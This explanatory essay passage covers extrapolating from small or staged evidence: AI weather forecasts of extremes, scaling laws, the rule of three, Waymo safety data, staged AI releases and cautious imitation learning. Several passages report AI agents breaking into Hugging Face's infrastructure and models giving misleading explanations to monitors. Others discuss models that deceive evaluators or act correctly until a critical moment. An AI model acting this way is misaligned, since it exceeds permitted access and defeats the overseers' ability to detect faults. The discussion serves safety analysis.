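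Critics replied that even a perfect forecaster could produce this result. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 36°C. The forecast that minimises the average squared error is the mean, 36.6°C. That forecast is 5.4 degrees too low on the days that reach 42°C, so someone who scores only those days will conclude that the forecaster can't predict records. A forecaster who says 42°C every day gets a perfect score on those days, because the false alarms on the other 90% don't count. Developers train AI models like GraphCast to keep their average error low, which pulls forecasts towards the middle of the range. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather.

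Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also scored the cases in which the forecast, rather than the observed weather, broke the record, and HRES still scored better. But in October, Zhang co-wrote a paper with Biegert and others, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which found that the ranking depends heavily on which score is used. The table shows its results for heat records in 2022.

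| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES does best when forecasts are judged only on observed records. A score that also counts false alarms favours the AI models at longer lead times, but it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. For every 1,000 heat records, HRES catches about 263 more than Aurora and raises about 878 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record caught. Someone who takes the forecasts at face value should prefer HRES if missing a record does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. They could also issue warnings whenever Aurora's forecast comes close to a record, which would change the comparison. After correcting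 for such differences in calibration, Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes.

Other October papers avoided the problem by testing AI models that give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63% of records in this way and the AI models missed 50–52%. Two standard reconstructions of the weather also disagree about which heat records occurred in 2022. They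 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 records but have only 317,000 in common, and the ranking of the models depends partly on which reconstruction is used as the truth.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of weather further beyond the old records. For heat two days ahead, the advantage of four AI models over the physics-based ensemble grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. But the sample contained only 28 cases that extreme, some of which may be from the same heatwave, and three of the four AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble on those cases. They scored better overall because they gave less probability to extreme heat that didn't occur. The physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. The AI models' advantage was less consistent for wind.

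These results undermine the claim that AI models generally fail on local records. They don't contradict the experiment with hidden cyclones, because a temperature that is new to London may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

Several AI models still have difficulty predicting strong winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the position of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble but underestimated their peak winds. More suitable training data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was trained partly on a cyclone database and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

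### Small language models as evidence about large ones

AI developers extrapolate from small models because a full training run is too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for how the loss L falls as the computing power C increases:

L(C) = aC^b + c

The exponent b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that such a formula accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted the share of a set of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve.

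Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it tends to change smoothly. Performance on a particular task may not change smoothly, for example when a problem takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a test of 100 such problems, a model that gets half the steps right and one that can't do any of them would probably both score zero. Scoring each step separately would distinguish them and give earlier warning of the rise, but only if the testers know what the steps are.

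Trends on tasks can also reverse. One test in the GPT-4 report measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 did well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

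Methods for checking models may not carry over between sizes either. For example, the probe that Canavan and colleagues trained to compare numbers was much better at telling safe commands from malicious ones in the larger of two models. A developer who had tested the probe only on the smaller model would have underestimated the method. With another method, testing only on a smaller model could lead the developer to overestimate it.

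Another kind of extrapolation keeps the model the same and increases the number of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest responses in a small sample of requests to forecast the worst behaviour in samples up to a thousand times larger. This works if the larger sample contains the same kinds of request, but not if users find a new way to misuse the model.

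### Easy questions in place of hard ones

People may eventually want AI systems to answer questions when nobody can check the answers. Researchers can simulate this with hard questions whose answers they know. They train a model on easy questions, without showing it the answers to the hard ones, and then grade its answers to the hard questions.

Results are mixed on whether models trained on questions of one difficulty do well on questions of another. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used questions ranging from primary-school science to university level, and found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had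 answered them, and found that training on one level of difficulty often gave limited benefits at others.

Even a perfect result on the small-scale test wouldn't distinguish between the two reporters from the vault example, because the test can't include questions that are too hard for the experts who supply the answers.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor to test whether a large model would learn to answer correctly or to copy its supervisor's mistakes. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and scored it against the true answers. The large model usually outperformed its supervisor, so it had not simply copied the mistakes. But they warned that the experiment could make the problem look easier than it is. Human mistakes might be easier for a future model to copy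 than a small model's, because it will have learned from so much human writing.

### No new mechanism between the scales

A small case supports a conclusion about a large one only if no new mechanism takes effect in the large one. A difference in size alone does not violate this condition. Friction acts on both a model ship and the full-size ship, so engineers can correct for the change in its strength. Lithium-7 did not break up in experiments with slow neutrons, and no correction to their results would have revealed that it could.

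Small-scale results can't establish the condition on their own, because "the trend continues" and "the trend continues up to a threshold" fit them equally well. Tests at several sizes help if the change is gradual. If it is abrupt, researchers can sometimes expose one component to full-scale conditions, for example by bombarding a sample of lithium-7 with fast neutrons. But they have to choose the right conditions. Laboratory tests on human blood cells did not reveal the danger before the TGN1412 trial. Afterwards, researchers produced a strong reaction in such cells by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it in solution.

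For an AI system, the new mechanism might be an ability, such as the ability to deceive evaluators. A model too weak to deceive them will pass their tests whether or not a stronger version would try to, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how the stronger version would behave.

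## Exposing a system to reality in stages

A new drug eventually has to go into people and a driverless car onto public roads, whatever the results in animals or on a test track. Staged exposure means using a system in the real world in steps of increasing size or stakes, with a chance to stop after each. Every step is a test, and its size limits the harm it can do.

Suppose a product harms one user in 100 and its maker doesn't know. Launching it to 10 million people at once would harm about 100,000 of them. If the maker starts with 100 users, there is a 63% chance that the product harms at least one, in which case the maker can stop. If it harms nobody, a second group of 1,000 will almost certainly reveal the problem. In this staged launch, the product harms about five people on average before the maker finds out.

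The limit holds only if the harm stays within the group and the maker notices it before starting the next step. In the TGN1412 trial, the volunteers received the drug about ten minutes apart, so the first reactions came too late to protect the others.

### The rule of three

A run of trials without a failure doesn't show that failures are impossible, but it does limit how common they can be. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

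(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can exclude failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

A candidate with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of producing that record, one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 97% chance, and one that never fails would be certain to produce it. The record is therefore strong evidence against the first candidate but hardly helps distinguish between the other two.

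*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in the study population, so they added comparison groups of patients who didn't take the drug. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a report of no events also depends on how thoroughly and how long the researchers looked.

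### A side effect of 1 in 50,000

Clinical trials are the most familiar form of staged exposure. The table uses typical sizes for each phase and a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000.

| Stage | People who take the drug | Rate excluded if nobody has the side effect | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 | Above 6% | 0.1% |
| Phase 2 | 300 | Above 1% | 0.6% |
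| Phase 3 | 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 6% |
| After approval | 1,000,000 | Above 0.0003% | Almost 100% |

A trial would need about 150,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including one case of a reaction that affects 1 patient in 50,000, so most drugs reach the market before anyone could have seen such a reaction. This is often acceptable. If a drug saves 1 patient in 100, a phase 3 trial with no fatal reactions shows that any such reaction is at least ten times rarer than the benefit. Regulators can then approve the drug without knowing whether the rate is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

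Even a million patients may not be enough to show that a treatment causes an illness if the illness also has other causes. If one person in 10,000 gets the illness anyway and the treatment adds 20 cases per million, doctors would see about 120 cases instead of 100, and chance alone often moves such a count by 10 in either direction.

When a side effect is first discovered after approval, regulatory guidance tells companies to estimate its frequency with the rule of three instead of counting the reports. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the effect look more common than it is. In the table's example, 3,000 trial patients without a case would give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times the true frequency.

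### How much larger the next stage can be

A record without failures is much better evidence about a small next stage than about a large one. Suppose that before any tests, every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 successful test flights, this probability is 91% for the next 100 flights, 50% for the next 1,000 and 0.01% for the next 10 million.

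Yet airliners do fly that much. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) put the Airbus A320 series at over 62 million flights, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification. The paper's explanation is that certifiers initially need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months, not in the aircraft type's whole lifetime. The record of those months then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

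The argument also relies on engineers' confidence that the software has no faults at all, based on how it was built and checked. If that confidence starts at 90%, the probability of trouble-free operation over any number of future flights stays at 90% or more as long as nothing fails. But the 90% is a prior that a thousand uneventful flights do little to test.

### What 270 million driverless miles establish

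In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that driverless cars match that death rate would take 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. The other rows do not assume a perfect record.

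| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to reach the first mileage figure for deaths and about 500 years to reach the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. They suggested pilot studies as a step in between, with regulations that change as evidence comes in.

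The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, more than every figure in the injury column and just short of the smallest figure for deaths. The company counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this comes to about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance.

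The comparison could still be biased, because Waymo chose the method and raised the human figure to allow for injuries that nobody reports to the police. But such adjustments are unlikely to account for a difference of over 80%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety sorted crash reports by its own standard and reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, based on about 50 million miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

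The same mileage is weak evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo, a motorcyclist who ran into the back of the car in September 2025 and was then hit by another car. With one failure in n trials, the 95% limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 1.09. To bring the limit down to that rate, Waymo would need about 435 million miles with no second death. Even this comparison is rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths.

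There were 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, about 3 compared with an expected 58. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, if whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths.

The rule of three also assumes that every trial tests the same system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because separate totals would be too small for a reliable comparison.

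### From city streets to freeways

Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets. In November 2025, it began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in stages, to a growing share of riders. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

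Both later caused trouble. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It brought the rides back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city that had them but kept operating on ordinary streets.

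So hundreds of millions of miles on streets had not shown that the cars could handle freeway construction zones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a worked example of how much evidence carries over. In it, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one, even though the new setting has fewer adverse conditions.

The staging did limit the damage. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions, and the regulator could withdraw permission for freeways alone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends acting on near misses like these, because they are much more common than serious crashes and so reveal a fault sooner. But the fixes made after the first pause had not worked, so pausing is useful only if somebody checks the repair before starting again.

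An error can also expose a system to conditions that its current stage was meant to exclude. In October 2025, before the public launch, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

### Expanding from a known safe set

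Some algorithms set the size of each step by calculation. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015 for problems such as tuning a robot, where every trial of a bad setting could break something. The algorithm needs a set of settings that are already known to be safe. It also needs a smoothness assumption, that safety changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the original version, which takes L as known. Write h for the lowest acceptable level of safety. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

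1. Try a setting from the safe set and measure how safe it was.
2. Use all the measurements so far to calculate a lower and an upper confidence bound on the safety of each setting.
3. Add a new setting to the safe set if it is close enough to a safe one, meaning that the safe setting's lower bound, minus L times the distance between them, is at least h.
4. Find the safe settings that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and choose the most uncertain of these for the next trial.

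*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) proves that, if its assumptions hold, an algorithm closely related to SafeOpt keeps every trial safe with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 99%.

Suppose engineers want to know how fast a delivery robot can take a corner. They measure its distance from the wall to within 2 centimetres, and any distance above zero is safe. They assume that this distance changes by at most 20 centimetres for each change of 1 metre per second in speed. They know that 1 metre per second is safe. To keep the example short, suppose they always try the fastest speed in the safe set.

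| Trial | Speed (m/s) | Measured distance (cm) | Lower bound (cm) | Fastest speed now in the safe set (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 38 | 1 + 38/20 = 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 21 | 19 | 2.9 + 19/20 = 3.85 |
| 3, if the trend continues | 3.85 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 3.85 + 9.5/20 ≈ 4.3 |
| 3, if the tyres lose grip at 3.5 | 3.85 | Hits the wall | – | – |

If the distance keeps falling steadily, the robot's speed approaches 4.8 metres per second in ever smaller steps and it never touches the wall. But if its tyres lose their grip at 3.5 metres per second, it crashes on the third trial, with no warning in the first two. Doubling L to 40 makes the steps smaller but only postpones the crash to the fifth trial. The crash doesn't contradict the proof, because a sudden loss of grip violates the proof's smoothness assumption. The engineers would have to learn about the grip some other way, for instance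 by testing a tyre on its own.

Cautious testing can miss the best setting even when the system has no abrupt point of failure. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that safe Bayesian optimization algorithms search for the best setting they can reach safely from the starting point, so they never find a better one that lies beyond a dangerous region.

### Releasing AI models in stages

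AI developers also expand access in steps, usually from internal use to a limited release and then to the general public. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who doubted that the staged release was much use because others could easily reproduce the model, but thought it might set a precedent.

By 2026 developers were using all three stages. In August Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April the company had withheld another model, Mythos Preview, from the public because of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI combined the last two stages in September. It planned to release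 GPT-6 Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

By the rule of three, if a limited release produces a million conversations without a serious failure, the developer can exclude failure rates above about 3 in a million. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would still mean 3,000 failures daily. Trusted testers are also a poor sample of the public, because developers choose people who are unlikely to misuse the model. A limited release therefore shows little about what criminals would do with the model.

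Internal use doesn't reliably contain harm, even though it seems the safest stage. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic used its unreleased model for coding and generating data, so an unnoticed flaw could have spread into other systems before any outsider used the model.

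This became a public argument on 24 November 2026, when Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise in which outsiders would get limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

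An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's report on the employees' warnings. Anthropic is right about accidents, as the Hugging Face break-in shows, but keeping a model internal does prevent misuse by the public, so the choice depends partly on which danger is greater. Of these proposals, only stopping training avoids exposure to a more capable model altogether.

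Going slowly helps only if developers can also see what goes wrong. Some of the unreleased models reportedly gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that behaved well until its general release would pass both earlier stages, much as the robot passed its first two trials.

### Hazards that no stage reveals

Some failures occur only at full scale. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A whole fleet stopping at once can block a city, even though other drivers can go around a single stopped car. A pilot with ten cars could not have shown that effect on traffic.

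Other harms take longer to appear than any stage lasts. Doctors prescribed the hormone DES to pregnant women for about three decades before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in daughters exposed in the womb. The daughters typically developed the cancer in their teens or early twenties. A two-year trial would have missed it even with a million mothers, and each new stage would have exposed more patients before the harm from the first stage was visible.

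Finally, staged exposure requires the ability to reverse a stage. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. If the first serious failure is irreversible, staged exposure can reveal it only when it is too late to stop.

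## Answering only when the surviving candidates agree

If the first serious failure would be irreversible, nobody can safely wait for it to find out which candidate is right. A system can instead keep every plausible candidate and answer a question only if they all give the same answer. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or asks a trusted source. In the city with three possible epidemics, such a system could forecast about 100 infected people on day 23, because all three candidates predict that. It would abstain if officials asked about the peak, because the candidates disagree about it.

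If one of the candidates is accurate, any answer they all share is also accurate, even if nobody knows which candidate that is. The drawback is that the system abstains on every question where the candidates disagree.

### Classifiers that may decline

Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of questions a classifier answers. They show that a classifier can be right every time it answers if the training labels contain no errors and the true rule is among the candidates.

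Suppose the rule is an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and each question is whether a given number is above it. After 98 labelled examples at random points, the thresholds that still fit the data disagree on an average of 2% of the range. The classifier declines to answer there and makes no mistakes on the other 98%. After 998 examples, it declines on only 0.2% of the range. But if all the questions fell in that 0.2%, it would answer none of them.

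Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let an adversary choose the questions. Their learner must be accurate whenever it answers, but it may say "I don't know", and it then receives the true answer. If the answers contain no noise, the simplest method is to say "I don't know" whenever the remaining candidates disagree. The true answer then rules out at least one of them, so a learner that starts with *n* candidates says "I don't know" at most *n* − 1 times.

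In one example, a regular at a bar (the instigator) starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another particular regular (the peacemaker) is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. A learner predicting fights needs to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

With a million candidates, the same limit is 999,999. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show how much this limit falls if the learner may make a few mistakes. The table gives their limits for a million candidates and yes-or-no questions.

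| Mistakes allowed | Most times the learner has to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

If exactly one of a million chemicals is toxic, a learner that is allowed one mistake can call every chemical harmless until it is wrong, while a learner allowed none has to ask about each new chemical until it finds the toxic one. Allowing one mistake can therefore save many questions, which is useful for a spam filter but not when the mistake would poison a city's water.

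### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda extended this idea to imitating a person, whom they call the demonstrator. People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, so each candidate gives probabilities for the demonstrator's actions, and a single action rarely refutes a candidate. The imitator also gets no practice rounds, because the world never resets after a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, have it repeat these steps:

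1. Use the demonstrator's actions so far to calculate each candidate's posterior.
2. Keep the leading candidates, using the same α rule as in the chemical plant example. A smaller α keeps more of them.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask |
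|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Candidate B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the two candidates agreed exactly, the imitator would never ask. If a third leading candidate gave action 1 probability 0.1 and action 2 probability 0.9, the imitator would take action 1 with probability 0.1 and action 2 with probability 0.3, and ask 60% of the time. The imitator never takes an action by itself if any leading candidate gives it probability zero, however strongly the others favour it.

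Suppose candidate A is right. The demonstrator chooses in the 10% of cases where the imitator asks, so action 2 happens with probability 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, or 1.1 times as often as if the demonstrator had made every choice. In general, this factor is at most 1 plus the probability of asking, as long as the true candidate is among the leaders. But the factors multiply across steps, so a hundred steps at 1.1 could make a particular chain of events about 14,000 times as likely. The imitator is therefore safe over a long period only if it soon has little reason to ask.

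Cohen and colleagues prove that it does ask less and less. Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of possible actions, and w for the prior of the true candidate. Then, adding up over all steps for ever,

expected sum of θ³ ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

The right side is finite, so θ has to shrink, but the questions need not stop. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a limit of this kind, and it would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and occasional ones after that.

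A second theorem shows that the true candidate is among the leaders at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%. The paper's main safety result limits how likely any event can become, based on how unlikely it would have been with the demonstrator in charge, so nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance.

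These results need three assumptions. The demonstrator's true policy must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. Someone has to set α well below w without knowing w. The result about unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

The numbers in the theorems are also far from practical. With the values above and two actions, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10³¹. Even at the first step, the limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has more than ten billion zeros after the decimal point. The theorems therefore show that a cautious imitator can exist, but not that running one is feasible.

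The algorithm may perform much better than its proofs guarantee. In a simulation, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. It started with about half a million candidates. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the agent 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. But the true candidate was on the list from the start, and none of the others had been designed to look right until a critical moment.

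### One query per candidate

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Michael Cohen presented an early version of the imitator to other AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano replied with a case in which any safe method would have to ask about nearly every decision. The table shows a four-candidate version of his case. "Left" is always correct, and going right on decision 4 would be catastrophic.

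| Decision | True candidate | Bad candidate 1 | Bad candidate 2 | Bad candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| 2 | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| 3 | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| 4 | Left | Right | Right | Right |

Before any queries, the candidates split three to one on every decision. The majority is right three times and catastrophically wrong once, and the split doesn't show which decision it gets wrong. So the system has to ask about decisions 1, 2 and 3, and each answer removes one bad candidate. If decision 4 had come first, one query would have removed all three, but nobody knows in advance when it will come.

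With a million candidates of this kind, the system could need 999,999 queries, the same limit that Li and colleagues found. If all candidates have equal priors, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano expected a correct model of a human to have such a small prior that this approach would be hopeless.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, answered with a sketch of an algorithm that usually asks far less. It assumes that the bad candidates have a total prior of at most ε and that the true candidate has a prior of at least δ, so it starts by discarding every candidate whose prior is below δ. In the simplest version, each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and every candidate predicts one of them with certainty. Let p₀ and p₁ be the total priors of the remaining candidates that predict 0 and 1, respectively.

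- If p₀ is larger than p₁ + ε, or p₁ is zero, answer 0.
- If p₁ is larger than p₀ + ε, or p₀ is zero, answer 1.
- Otherwise ask, and drop every candidate that was wrong.

If one side leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the bad candidates, so the algorithm can answer even when some candidates disagree.

It asks only when the two sides are almost level. At first, each query therefore removes about half of the remaining prior, and after about log₂(1/ε) queries the remainder is down to roughly ε. From then on a query may remove only one candidate, but each has a prior of at least δ, so at most about ε/δ of them are left. The total is roughly

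log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

| Prior of all bad candidates, ε | Least prior of the true one, δ | log₂(1/ε) | ε/δ | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 17 | 10 | about 27 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1,000 | about 1,010 |
| 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 10 | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

A person could answer a thousand queries in a few days, but answering 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe, even at a billion a second.

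Christiano agreed that this settled how many queries are necessary when the demonstrator is predictable. For a demonstrator who acts partly at random, Christiano guessed that the second term would become ε²/δ², which would turn the thousand queries in the middle row into a million. Kosoy's sketch also relies on the assumption that any predictor without bad candidates is safe, even though honest candidates make mistakes too. Kosoy said that this still needed a formal justification. The sketch's other assumption is that asking never does harm, which Kosoy said people should question.

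### Counting the bad candidates

Whether the method is practical therefore depends on ε/δ, and Christiano and Cohen expected very different values for this ratio. Both assumed that each extra bit in a candidate's description halves its prior probability.

Christiano put a substantial probability on a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than the shortest bad one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Padding a bad candidate that is 100 bits shorter with 100 meaningless bits gives 2¹⁰⁰ different bad candidates, each the same length as the correct one.

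Cohen's best guess was that the true candidate is shorter than the bad ones. A bad candidate has to predict the demonstrator correctly until the moment it errs, so it must contain a way of working out the right answer, plus something that determines when to depart from it. Removing that extra part would leave a shorter, correct candidate. Christiano objected that the part that works out the right answer can be longer than the bad candidate containing it. A program of a few lines can generate and run a program of a million lines, and a bad candidate might contain the right answer only in that compressed form.

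Cohen also thought that the worst case overstates the number of queries needed. If a thousand bad candidates all err on the same decision, a single query removes them all, and many candidates are likely to err on the same important decisions. Christiano replied that a bad candidate gains nothing by erring when the system is sure to ask, so the errors of capable candidates should be spread more evenly over the opportunities.

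In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter later made a related argument about one kind of bad candidate, which explains the data as the output of intelligent beings simulating a world like ours. They argue that a candidate that draws on the same set of possible worlds directly, without the beings, has a shorter description. If leaving out the beings saved 20 bits, the direct candidate's prior probability would be about a million times as high.

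These arguments make a low ratio plausible but don't establish it. Ruling out a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ would require comparing the lengths of two descriptions, each a trillion bits long, to within 100 bits. Nobody has written either description, and an informal argument about which one has more parts is much too coarse.

### Running many candidates at once

A system can detect a disagreement only if it has each candidate's prediction. If it has to run a thousand candidates for every question, an answer that costs one cent with a single model costs $10. Christiano warned that efficient learning methods probably run one candidate most of the time, so the computation needed for each answer could rise by a factor of about ε/δ. If that ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, running the candidates would be as infeasible as asking the queries.

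Cohen replied that the method needs little more computation than an ideal learner that picks the single most probable candidate. That learner already has to evaluate every candidate to find the best one, and the cautious version only has to keep the runners-up as well. Abram Demski, who discussed the method with Cohen after publishing *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), objected that neural network training adjusts one network step by step and never compares a list of rivals, so there are no runners-up to keep.

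Developers could save earlier versions of the network, but these would be similar to the final one and mostly worse. They could also train a hundred networks from different random starts, but that takes a hundred times as much compute, and the networks may still make the same mistakes, as the ensembles described earlier did. Kosoy suggested training a second model for each question to give the opposite answer, and checking how much harder that was. This would look for disagreement on the question that matters, but every question would need a new training run.

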